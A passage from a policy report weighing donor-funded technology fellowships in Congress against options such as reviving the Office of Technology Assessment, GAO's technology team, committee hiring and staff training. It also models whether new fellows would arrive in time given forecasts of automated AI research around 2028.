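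Companies also have far more money to spend on influencing policy than the fellowship programmes do. TechCongress's 2024 budget and Horizon's spending that year add up to about $8 million, less than a third of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. A fellow spends far longer with an office than a lobbyist does, so each dollar spent on fellowships may have more influence. But a member of Congress who rejected all donor-funded help to stay independent would probably rely more on companies.

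The public can find out who paid for these trips more easily than who paid for a fellowship. Privately paid travel must be publicly disclosed, which is part of why Shaw and David Moore could write about the trips, and Moore worked from House and Senate disclosures. The House requires no comparable report on who pays a fellow, even one who spends a year working on AI bills.

### Whether technical staff resist lobbying better

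TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, argues that fellows protect Congress from special interests because people who understand technology are harder to mislead. Moore himself relied on a company's lobbyist in 2013, which illustrates the danger of lacking that expertise.

Hall and Deardorff's work suggests that such cases are fairly rare. They expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind mainly when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Moore's situation in 2013 was close to this, as an aide with a vote approaching and no firm view on the technical question. Lobbyists usually help allies, whom they have little reason to lie to, and being caught lying can ruin a lobbyist's career. A fellow who can spot false claims offers less protection against accurate, useful help that only one side receives.

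A technologist could make an office more receptive to lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff think legislators are limited less by a lack of information than by a lack of capacity to use it. An office with a machine-learning specialist can use a company's 60-page technical proposal that would otherwise go unread. But the office can also do more of its own research, so it needs the company's less. Which effect is larger probably depends on the fellow and the subject.

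The direct evidence for Moore's argument is mostly what fellows and their supervisors told David Shorr for the 2018 evaluation, which had no comparison group. Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by giving former fellows, finalists and ordinary aides the same lobbying memo, with a few false technical claims planted in it, and seeing who caught the errors.

The test should include a second memo from an AI safety nonprofit. People tend to check an opponent's claims more carefully than a friend's. A fellow who arrives already worried about catastrophe may question everything Nvidia says about chips but accept a weak argument from a group they admire. If so, technical staff would protect an office from some interests but not from others, including those closest to the fellow's funder.

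## Permanent experts and training for existing staff

To get technical advice without relying on fellows paid by outside organizations, Congress could fund a permanent advisory body, hire its own technologists, or train the aides it already employs. The table compares these options with hosting such a fellow.

| | Cost to taxpayers | How soon it helps | Who controls it | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
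| Outside-paid fellow | No salary | A month or two after arriving | The host office, though donors pay | The end of the term |
| A new technology assessment office | About $100 million a year, by one estimate | Briefings quickly; major reports in a year or more | A board of members from both parties | Loss of its funding |
| The Government Accountability Office's technology team | Perhaps $38 million a year in staff costs | From 24 hours for a consultation | The agency's head | Cuts to the whole agency |
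| A technologist on a committee's staff | About $121,000 a year in salary | Within months of being hired | The committee's majority or minority | An election, or a better offer |
| A course for serving aides | Little, if donors pay | Days or weeks | The organiser | The aide's departure |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the experts in the president's agencies. Over more than two decades, OTA produced about 750 publications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, these included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The number of major studies was therefore much smaller. The law capped OTA's staff at 143 for its last decade, but the office also used many contractors.

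OTA was better protected against bias than a fellowship is. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and its reports set out policy options without recommending one. But only a committee chair, the board or the director could start an assessment, which made OTA less useful to ordinary members. Although it gave briefings and informal advice sooner, its major reports could take 18 months or more, and critics complained that Congress had often decided by then.

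In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding OTA as part of its cuts to the cost of government. Rep. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but said other agencies did the same work. The office had also made enemies, including Sen. Jesse Helms, who called its critical work on President Reagan's missile defence plan "pernicious and distorted". Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, said in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) that such prominent work was part of the reason the office got into trouble.

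Some Republicans defended the office. Sen. Chuck Grassley, a member of its board, said one study of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers had saved $368 million, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. That is nearly 17 times the office's final annual budget of $22 million. Grassley was not neutral, but even a tenth of that saving would have paid for the office for more than a year.

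Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act included none. Support in the House has since fallen. A bill to modernise and rename the office had 51 cosponsors in that Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after, and only one of them was a Republican. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Staff for Thom Tillis, the bill's main Republican supporter in the Senate, said he did not plan to sponsor it again.

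Six million dollars would pay for only a small start. OTA's final budget is worth about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that the whole legislative branch costs very little compared with the rest of the government. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

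### The Government Accountability Office's technology team

Opponents of reviving OTA say the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has already replaced it. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 people. The team had 157 by August 2023, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. The team is larger than OTA's permanent staff was, but it also audits federal science programmes.

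By February 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, including two on generative AI in the previous year, and 53 two-page explainers, which take about three months each to produce. GAO's specialists also advise offices directly, sometimes within 24 hours, by reviewing draft bills, analysing data or helping to prepare hearings. This is close to what a fellow does, but a fellow is in the office every day, while the team gave just over 90 such consultations in 2024, or about one for every six members of Congress.

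Congress may already be spending nearly as much on this team as it once spent on OTA, adjusted for inflation. GAO's staff costs averaged about $215,000 per full-time job in 2025, according to figures in *Fiscal Year 2027*, testimony by its acting head (Brown, 2026). At that rate, 175 people would cost about $38 million a year. The actual cost could be higher if scientists cost more than auditors.

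The team has less independence than its size suggests. *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) warned that an audit agency's procedures for approving work could hold back a more experimental office. It called for the team to have its own budget line and more control over its research. Kosar considers the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. In the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Graves and Daniel Schuman argued for keeping GAO's team and reviving OTA with a different specialisation.

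A permanent body can work quickly. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which, according to Transformer, published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

A bigger problem is that GAO's technical capacity may not last. In 2025 House members tried to cut its budget by nearly half. Gene Dodaro, who then ran the agency, warned that it would have to shed at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce, according to MeriTalk. He also said it would have to stop all technical assistance. The attempt failed, but in 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a 25% cut, Roll Call reported.

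Both proposals would also have restricted GAO's power to sue when a president withholds money that Congress has approved. The technology team was therefore probably not the main target, but it could lose its staff in a dispute over GAO's other work. Even GAO's own budget request for 2027 would leave the agency with about 10% fewer staff than it had in 2024.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, has drafted a bill to protect the team. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law for ten years, provide $13.4 million a year and create a fellowship within the team. The money would pay for about 60 people at GAO's average cost, so most of the team would still depend on the agency's general budget. Funding set years in advance would give the team some protection that OTA lacked, although a later Congress could cancel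 the funding.

### Hiring experts directly

An aide can explain a technology to a member of Congress and, unlike an advisory body, can also help the member decide what to do politically. Irwin says the AI specialist whom Rep. Nathaniel Moran plans to hire for the Congress that begins in January 2027 will work alongside the legislative aide who would normally cover the subject.

Moran has introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. But Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, and so has less access to their experts. The new aide will answer to Moran, and no outside sponsor will choose the candidates.

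It is too early to call this the start of a trend, though Irwin writes that other members are expected to follow. Moran is looking for someone who knows AI, policy research or national security, so the person hired may not be a technologist. The post is also a fellowship for one Congress, with no guarantee that it will continue.

Committees could hire technologists fairly cheaply. Hiring one for the majority and one for the minority on each of Congress's 36 standing committees would take 72 people. At the median pay for policy specialists on House committees, their salaries would total about $8.7 million a year, less than a tenth of Graves's estimate for a new OTA. They would also work where members revise bills. But some would probably want higher pay, and many could lose their jobs if the majority changed.

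Committees can also borrow permanent experts from GAO, and they used to be able to borrow them from the Congressional Research Service. A borrowed analyst gives a committee much of what it would get from a fellow, but taxpayers pay the salary and the analyst has a permanent job to return to. Expanding these loans would be a sensible first step because the experts already work for Congress, although each loan leaves their agency with one fewer analyst.

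NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), another draft bill, would create a small office to lend specialists to committees and help them recruit their own. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended a similar office in 2019. The new office would also keep a database of science and technology fellows and their openings, but the draft does not require it to record who pays them. In 2021, TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, asked Congress for a public register that would show the original source of each fellow's funding and any organisation it passed through.

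Britain has tried to solve the pay problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, according to Transformer. The institute is part of the government rather than Parliament, so it is a better model for American agencies than for Congress. House members already set their aides' pay, up to a ceiling. Without larger office budgets, letting them pay an AI expert more would mostly leave less money for the rest of their staff.

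### Training people already in post

Training can reach aides who understand Congress but don't know how AI works. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration about AI policy. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides.

Georgetown University has a six-week course for congressional aides from both parties and both chambers. It is less about AI than about making laws work in practice, which now usually depends on technology, according to *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, from the university's McCourt School of Public Policy. Emily Tavoulareas, a founder of the US Digital Service, designed and led the course. The Georgetown and foundation programmes call their participants fellows, but they already have government jobs and don't fill vacancies.

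None of the three organisers appears to have published evidence that its course improves aides' work. The Foundation for American Innovation and Horizon do report results for a three-day workshop they run together. Nearly 90% of last year's 42 participants were more excited about a policy career afterwards, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*. But the workshop is mainly for people considering such a career, and enthusiasm is a poor measure of what an aide has learned.

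Fong and colleagues' study of oversight training tracked whether aides stayed in Congress, not whether they became better at their work. A course organiser could measure improvement by asking participants to assess a technical claim in a draft bill before and after the course, and giving the same task to aides on the waiting list.

Training is still a reasonable bet, because research links experienced aides to more effective lawmaking. Teaching a veteran aide the basics of AI may be easier than teaching an engineer how to get a bill through committee. Six weeks of training won't enable the aide to check an engineer's calculations, but it may teach them to recognise a suspicious claim and ask GAO about it. The typical aide spends only about three years on Capitol Hill, so Congress would have to keep training new people.

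Training can also depend on donors. The Hewlett and Packard foundations pay for Georgetown's pilot, and Packard has also funded TechCongress and Horizon. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to hear from AI companies in San Francisco. Replacing fellows with courses like these would reduce the free labour donors provide, but not their influence over what aides learn. As a publicly funded alternative, GAO holds regular sessions on science and technology for congressional staff.

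### Whether free fellows discourage public spending

Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress depends on outsiders for this expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". One possible answer is that free fellows make it easier for Congress not to hire its own experts.

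Moore argued the opposite to Congress in 2021, saying that fellowships were helping to build permanent capacity. Congress had hired some TechCongress alumni and created its own Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Moore said was modelled on TechCongress. A team of TechCongress fellows had also tested a proposed digital service for Congress, and the House later set up a permanent digital services team.

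The digital service is the best of these examples because public employees took over work that fellows had tried out. But House leaders from both parties had already proposed the service, so it might have existed without the fellows. The new fellowship shows that Congress will sometimes pay for technical help, though its fellows are also temporary.

According to the Belfer Center, congressional offices and committees wanted 100 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in one year, but there was money for only 33. If free fellows were the main reason that Congress did not hire scientists, as the rival claim holds, we would expect the offices that missed out to have hired some themselves. The center reports unmet demand but no rise in hiring, which suggests that tight budgets matter more. However, some offices may have decided to wait for a free fellow the following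 year.

Following those offices for several years would give a better answer. Moore's claim would look stronger if offices that got a fellow later created more technical posts than those that did not. If they created fewer, fellows would probably be replacing permanent staff. The comparison would have to account for how fellows choose their hosts, since they may prefer offices that already care about science.

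History doesn't support a strong version of either claim. The association's fellowships began in 1973 and ran alongside OTA for more than 20 years. Congress closed OTA two decades before TechCongress began, and GAO's team more than tripled in size while TechCongress and Horizon were growing. Free fellows evidently did not stop Congress from paying for experts, but there is little sign that they caused GAO's team to grow.

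Fellows are more likely to take the place of permanent staff within a single office, where a flat budget makes another free fellow more attractive than hiring the previous one permanently. A sponsor could discourage this by giving priority to offices that agree to pay part of a fellow's second-year salary. But that would favour offices with money to spare and might exclude some that need the help most.

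Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs permanent in-house capacity. If Congress and the agencies built that capacity, they would need far fewer fellows from Horizon. Maurice Turner, a former TechCongress fellow, told The Fulcrum that Congress should develop its own experts instead of relying on outside programmes to bring in a handful.

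Some temporary experts would still be useful, because a specialist who spends ten years in Congress will lose touch with how companies build AI. For a similar reason, Graves and Lips wanted GAO's permanent team to bring in people for short projects, as OTA once did. But Congress could choose and pay these people itself, as the Tech FUTURES bill proposes, so their host offices would not have to worry about a donor's motives.

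## Whether the payoff comes in time if advanced AI is near

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that applications for its 2027 class closed on 30 August 2026 and that successful applicants must be able to start full-time work by August 2027. A fellow who starts then will serve until August 2028, or until August 2029 with a second term. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about seven months after that fellow's first day.

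The table combines the schedule that Binghamton University reposted with OpenAI's target. It assumes that the fellow starts as late as Horizon allows.

| Date | Event | Years since application |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2026 | Applications close | 0 |
| End of November 2026 | Horizon has made most of its offers | 0.25 |
| January 2027 | Part-time training starts, and a new Congress begins | 0.35 |
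| April and May 2027 | Fellows look for a host | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| August 2027 | Fellows start work | 1 |
| October 2027 | Fellows have learned enough to be useful | 1.17 |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target date | 1.5 |
| August 2028 | First term ends | 2 |
| August 2029 | Second term ends | 3 |

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the planned system would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. Fortune (2026) reported that it would also set its own research questions. The company met its previous goal on time, announcing in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

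OpenAI could miss this target. People there still decide which ideas to pursue, and in the six months to July they had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects computing power and the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. It also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after a security incident involving its agents.

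### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder." Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that engineers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain, which is the speed multiple minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

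The starting speed-up from AI is uncertain. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by about a year, to May 2029.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that models can complete, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo's comparison of actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published earlier, suggested a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. Halstead is less confident, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All three forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the dates later.

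Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that some of the forecasters with the best records on AI saw a 10% chance of automated AI research that year. Todd also cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026) compares several predictions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median date of 2050 in a survey that ended in May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. By contrast, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

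Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these definitions. An AI company could automate its own coding long before AI outperforms top lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price. But the forecasters also disagree about the speed of progress, and those who expected slower progress have been less accurate lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

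Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. OpenAI restated its goal 18 months before the target date. If the same ratio held over that longer period, which is a big assumption, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

### What a fellow adds by a given date

A simple model shows how much these dates matter. Measured from the application, a fellow starts work at year 1, becomes useful two months later, and finishes the term at year 2. The fellow then has a 30% chance of staying in government, which is close to both TechCongress's conversion rate and the gap that Linos and colleagues found between fellows and finalists. Each useful year is worth 1 unit until year 6 and 3 units after that, because the former fellow is by then senior enough to make decisions.

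| Period | Years | Value per year | Chance of being there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful part of the fellowship | 0.83 | 1 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Junior service, years 2 to 6 | 4 | 1 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Senior service, years 6 to 10 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 3.6 |
| Total by year 10 | | | | 5.63 |

By year 1.5 (March 2028 for this class), the fellow has been useful for a third of a year and has added about 0.3 units. By year 3, the total is about 1.1 units, which is 0.83 plus one year at a 30% chance. By year 10, in August 2036, the total is about 5.6 units, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the four senior years.

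The weights are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much more a senior official with technical knowledge contributes than a fellow, so three times is a guess. Holding the 30% constant is also generous, since the gap Linos and colleagues found shrank over time. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Version | By March 2028 | By August 2029 | By August 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
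| Senior years worth 1 unit instead of 3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Chance of staying falls from 30% to 10% by year 9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Fellow serves a second term | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Fellow reaches a desk after two months instead of a year | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.4 |

In the last row the fellow also becomes senior ten months earlier. The changes to seniority and retention make no difference by March 2028, because the fellow is still in the first term. A faster start nearly triples the value by then, but adds only 13% by 2036. A sponsor that expects short timelines should therefore care most about how quickly fellows start. Whether they stay matters more if timelines are long.

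### Averaging over uncertain timelines

Few people are certain about when advanced AI will arrive, so the useful number is an average. Suppose that work in government stops mattering once the main decisions about AI have been made, and that someone gives a 25% chance to this happening by March 2028, 35% to August 2029 and 40% to August 2036. The expected value of a fellow is then:

0.25 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 1.13 + 0.40 × 5.63 = 2.7 units

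The longest scenario accounts for 82% of this total. If the chances are instead 60% for the shortest scenario, 30% for the middle one and 10% for the longest, the average is 1.1 units, and the longest scenario still accounts for half of it. Even a small chance of long timelines adds a lot to the average because a fellow can accumulate much more value in ten years than in 18 months.

This result assumes that a year of work is equally valuable in every scenario, which many people who expect advanced AI soon would reject. If the government makes its most important decisions about AI in early 2028, a month of good advice then could be worth far more than a month in 2034. For the shortest scenario to matter as much as the longest, the earlier month would have to be worth 27 times as much under the first set of probabilities, but only about three times as much under the second. Someone who is fairly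 sure that advanced AI is near can therefore reasonably ignore most of the long-term benefit. To do the same, someone who thinks this merely possible would have to believe that the next two years will be much more decisive.

### The case that new fellows come too late

Most career advice assumes that a field will change little while someone trains for it. If advanced AI is near, a person who spends several years earning credentials may finish just as those credentials stop being useful. The chances to affect policy may also come in a few brief, unpredictable periods instead of being spread over 30 years. In that case, taking a job close to the decisions now, even a junior one, would be better than preparing for a better job in 2032.

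A further argument is that fewer people can act if advanced AI arrives soon. If AI research becomes automated in 2028, only people already in government or close to it can do much about it, so each of them matters more than if automation takes until 2045 and thousands of others have time to join. Someone who considers short, medium and long timelines equally likely might therefore put well over a third of their effort into preparing for the short ones.

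Both arguments count against a programme that takes a year to place an applicant, and even more against giving it a new grant. Horizon was due to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November, so money it receives in December 2026 will mostly pay for later classes. If Horizon keeps to the same calendar, its 2028 class will start work in the summer of 2028, after OpenAI's target date. Horizon also had enough in reserve at the end of 2024 to cover nearly four years of spending, so a new gift might not change anything it does before 2028.

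Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors partly because Horizon could use more money without displacing other funders. The recommendation was reasonable given the evidence Founders Pledge had, but Founders Pledge did not consider when advanced AI might arrive. A donor who expects it soon would need to know how many additional people a grant would put in government before 2028.

The argument is weaker if important decisions remain after an automated researcher arrives. OpenAI wrote that whether to go on to fully self-improving AI should depend on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Congress could still be making those choices in late 2028. If those choices took one more year, the relevant point in the model would be year 2.5, by which time a fellow has added about 1 unit, three times as much as by March 2028. Members of Congress would also have help from people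 who joined their staffs in 2027.

### Help within months

Defenders of fellowships can reply that the benefit begins well before ten years have passed. Fellows typically take on real responsibility within about two months, so a Horizon fellow who arrives in August 2027 would have four or five useful months before March 2028.

That is enough time for a fellow to prepare a hearing, help write letters to AI companies, and check a lobbyist's claims about a bill that is already moving, but a new bill takes longer. Kiri Wagstaff joined Sen. Mark Kelly's office around the start of September 2023, and Kelly introduced the consumer education bill eleven months later. A fellow who began in August 2027 and worked at that pace would see a first bill introduced in July 2028.

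Fellowships pay off soonest in offices that already have AI work under way. A fellow who joins a committee while it is revising an AI bill can improve the bill within weeks, but one who joins an office with no plans for AI will probably spend the first four months finding a subject to work on.

### Fellows already in post

Earlier classes matter too, not just the 2027 one. Horizon planned to train and place 35 people in 2026, and those who started that summer should already be useful. If they take a second term, they will still be in government in March 2028. Some former fellows also hold permanent government jobs, though probably only about a dozen TechCongress alumni work in Congress at any one time.

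TechCongress has a gap between classes each winter. One class leaves by December, and the next does not start in an office until late February or March. TechCongress announced its 2026 class's placements in the spring, after the search for offices had ended. If the programme keeps this schedule, by March 2028 its 2027 fellows will have left, and its 2028 fellows will still be choosing an office or learning the job.

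Past spending on fellowships may pay off in time because earlier classes already exist, but that doesn't show that a new grant will. For a donor in December 2026, the more relevant question is whether money can keep people already trained from leaving.

### When a crisis finds an expert in place

The strongest reason to place experts before they are needed is that some events move faster than any hiring process. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Even a fellowship that could fill a post in six weeks would have been too late for that meeting. An official who already understood the model's abilities could have briefed Bessent beforehand.

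The same events show how hard it is to choose the right office in advance. Six months before Horizon's account, Treasury had done very little on AI policy. An executive order then put it in charge of coordinating the use of AI to find software flaws, and gave it a role in designing a secret test of models' hacking skills. The order gave the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models, only a consulting role. Within weeks, Commerce became more central again when it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one model.

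A sponsor that placed its experts where AI policy was most active in 2025 would probably have chosen Commerce over Treasury. Spreading fellows across several agencies might have worked better, but most of them would still have been in the wrong place when the crisis came. As an alternative, the president has directed the Office of Personnel Management in a memorandum to create a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on when needed. These experts can go wherever the problem is, but they won't know the agency's people or procedures when they arrive.

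Congress is easier to plan for because its committees have fairly stable responsibilities. Whatever happens with AI, the Senate Commerce Committee will probably deal with some of it. An expert on committee staff is therefore more likely to be useful than one in an agency that may not get a role.

One expert can also make a large difference at an agency with few people working on AI. Horizon writes that some agencies with important duties under the new orders have at most a handful of full-time AI staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained several new tasks after losing about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon was recruiting when it wrote this and had a reason to stress the shortage, but the orders themselves list the new duties.

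### If timelines are long

If the LEAP panel's median forecast of 2050 is about right, fellows who start in 2027 will have more than 20 years to gain experience before advanced AI arrives. Fellowships would then work over the long term much as their founders intended, with most of the value coming when former fellows run offices and agencies.

Todd's comparison is a reason to give the panel's date less weight, but not to ignore it. Forecasters can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right that AI will take decades to do 90% of office work at a reasonable cost. The panel's answers, given in April and May 2026, also predate OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its research intern goal.

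In Qureshi's summary, Todd advises people to plan for three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and not to all bet on the shortest. A senior official has the most influence now and should act on short timelines, while a recent graduate has little influence yet and can reasonably prepare for later. Fellowship classes include both kinds of people. Funding a 23-year-old junior fellow at a think tank is mostly an investment in the 2030s, and a sponsor could judge that fellowship by different standards from one given to an engineer with 15 years' experience.

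Policy can also affect the timelines. Lifland and colleagues forecast what would happen if nobody slowed development. If Congress required companies to pause before training a much stronger model, an automated researcher would arrive later, and more classes of fellows would be in place by then. Nobody knows how likely such a law is, or whether fellows would make it more likely. But donors shouldn't treat March 2028 as fixed when they are paying people to advise the government on whether to slow development.

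### Six fellows in 46 days

AAAS has shown that a fellowship can start much faster. On 21 July 2023 it issued an urgent call for AI specialists to work in Congress, with a deadline of 5 August. Ahearn forwarded the call to a mailing list of linguistic anthropologists (*Urgent*, 2023), so it reached well beyond computer science departments. By 5 September the six fellows were working in the Senate, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

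The whole process took 46 days from the call and about a month from the deadline, whereas Horizon's ordinary programme can take a year from its deadline.

AAAS had advantages that a new programme would lack. It had run congressional fellowships for 50 years, so it already had staff, contacts and training. It needed only six people, and senators were competing to lead on AI that summer. Finding 35 good candidates and 35 willing offices in six weeks would be much harder, so a fast programme probably has to be small or recruit several small groups a year.

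AAAS ran the rapid-response group again the following year. UC Santa Cruz announced that Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist on its faculty, would join the group for the 2024–25 academic year. The group kept its name, but because it follows the academic year, it can't respond to a crisis in February.

Horizon could shorten its calendar without copying AAAS. If fellows looked for a host while training, they could begin in April instead of August. Fellows with jobs would have less time to give notice, and students would not have graduated yet, so Horizon might offer the early start only to people who could take it.

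Haste can also lead to worse choices. Under the model's first set of probabilities, a fellow who starts work after two months is worth roughly 3.3 units, compared with 2.7 for one who starts after a year. The faster route is therefore better unless rushing reduces each fellow's value by more than about a sixth. If only the period before March 2028 counted, the faster route would be better even if rushing reduced that value by well over half.

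### Experienced recruits

Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship makes the trade-off between speed and long-term investment explicit. Its call, reposted by Ogar (2026) in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, sought people who could contribute "from day one". The main track was for established professionals, typically with two to six or more years of experience, and paid $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows, usually with at least ten years of experience, would get $250,000 or more.

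These salaries are 31% to 54% above Horizon's standard rate on the main track, and at least 92% above it on the senior one. Starting ten months earlier would nearly triple a main-track fellow's value by March 2028, enough to justify the higher salary. By August 2029, the earlier start would add only 22%, which is less than the increase in salary. So if the important decisions come after about 2029, Horizon needs these recruits to be better at the job as well as start sooner. They may well be better, especially if they have worked in the host agency before.

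Waiting for a security clearance can cancel out the time saved by selecting fellows quickly. Horizon warns that the highest clearances can take a year or more, which is at least as long as the first term of its standard fellowship. For its fast programme, it therefore prefers applicants who have or once had a clearance. Some AI work at the Energy Department, Commerce and Treasury needs no clearance, and if advanced AI is near, those posts are the obvious choice for a specialist who is new to government.

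Horizon has a fast programme for the executive branch but not for Congress, although congressional offices can take a fellow within weeks and most of their work needs no clearance. AAAS's experience suggests that fast placements would be easier in Congress.

### Before the new Congress settles in

The Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029 will be in office on OpenAI's target date and for ten months afterwards. Members hire most of their staff and choose their priorities in the first few months, so they will have made many of these decisions before a Horizon fellow arrives in August 2027.

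It is nearly too late to place new fellows before the next Congress starts. If a call went out on 5 December 2026 and kept to AAAS's 2023 timetable, fellows would start work on about 20 January. They would miss the first day but still arrive well before fellows from either of the regular programmes. The winter holidays would slow placement, and many members would not yet know their committees.

TechCongress could save more time in future years. It stopped taking applications for the 2027 class on 25 June, and its selection process takes eight to ten weeks, so it could have chosen its fellows by early September. Fellows then wait until January for a three-week orientation. If TechCongress held the orientation in November, fellows could begin interviewing in December and join offices in January instead of late February or March. This would be harder every second year, when the November election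 decides which offices will exist, but committees and members who are sure to return could still interview fellows early.

### Keeping trained people or adding new ones

Helping current and former fellows can also produce results sooner, because they need little training. A 2026 Horizon fellow who renews in August 2027 would add half a unit by March 2028, while a new fellow starting at the same time would add only a third of a unit, because they would spend two months learning.

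Renewal has a smaller advantage than it first appears to, because fellows who renew might otherwise have found permanent government jobs. If three in ten would have, renewal adds only 0.35 units, almost the same as a new fellow. The case for renewal depends on a second year being more productive than the first, as some of David Shorr's interviewees believed. If it is 50% more productive, renewal adds about 0.5 units by March 2028, even after allowing for the fellows who would have found permanent jobs. A new fellow still offers more in the long run, because they may go on to a career in government.

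Grants to former fellows could work even faster if they paid for a move into an office that urgently needed help. Horizon's Career Accelerator is a partial example. It took applications until 21 June 2026 and runs part-time from September 2026 to May 2027 (Horizon, 2026), so its participants finish before the next class of fellows starts work. Participants can also request funding at any point during the programme. But nine months of part-time support is designed for people planning a career, and an emergency version would have to make funding decisions within days.

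The cheapest step for agencies may be to keep the people they have. The US Tech Force's first engineers started in the spring of 2026. Those on the two-year tours that Newhouse describes will begin to leave in the spring of 2028, within weeks of OpenAI's target date. The House bill to give such recruits a quicker path to permanent jobs would therefore be most useful if Congress passed it in 2027. If it passes in late 2028, many of the first group will already have left.
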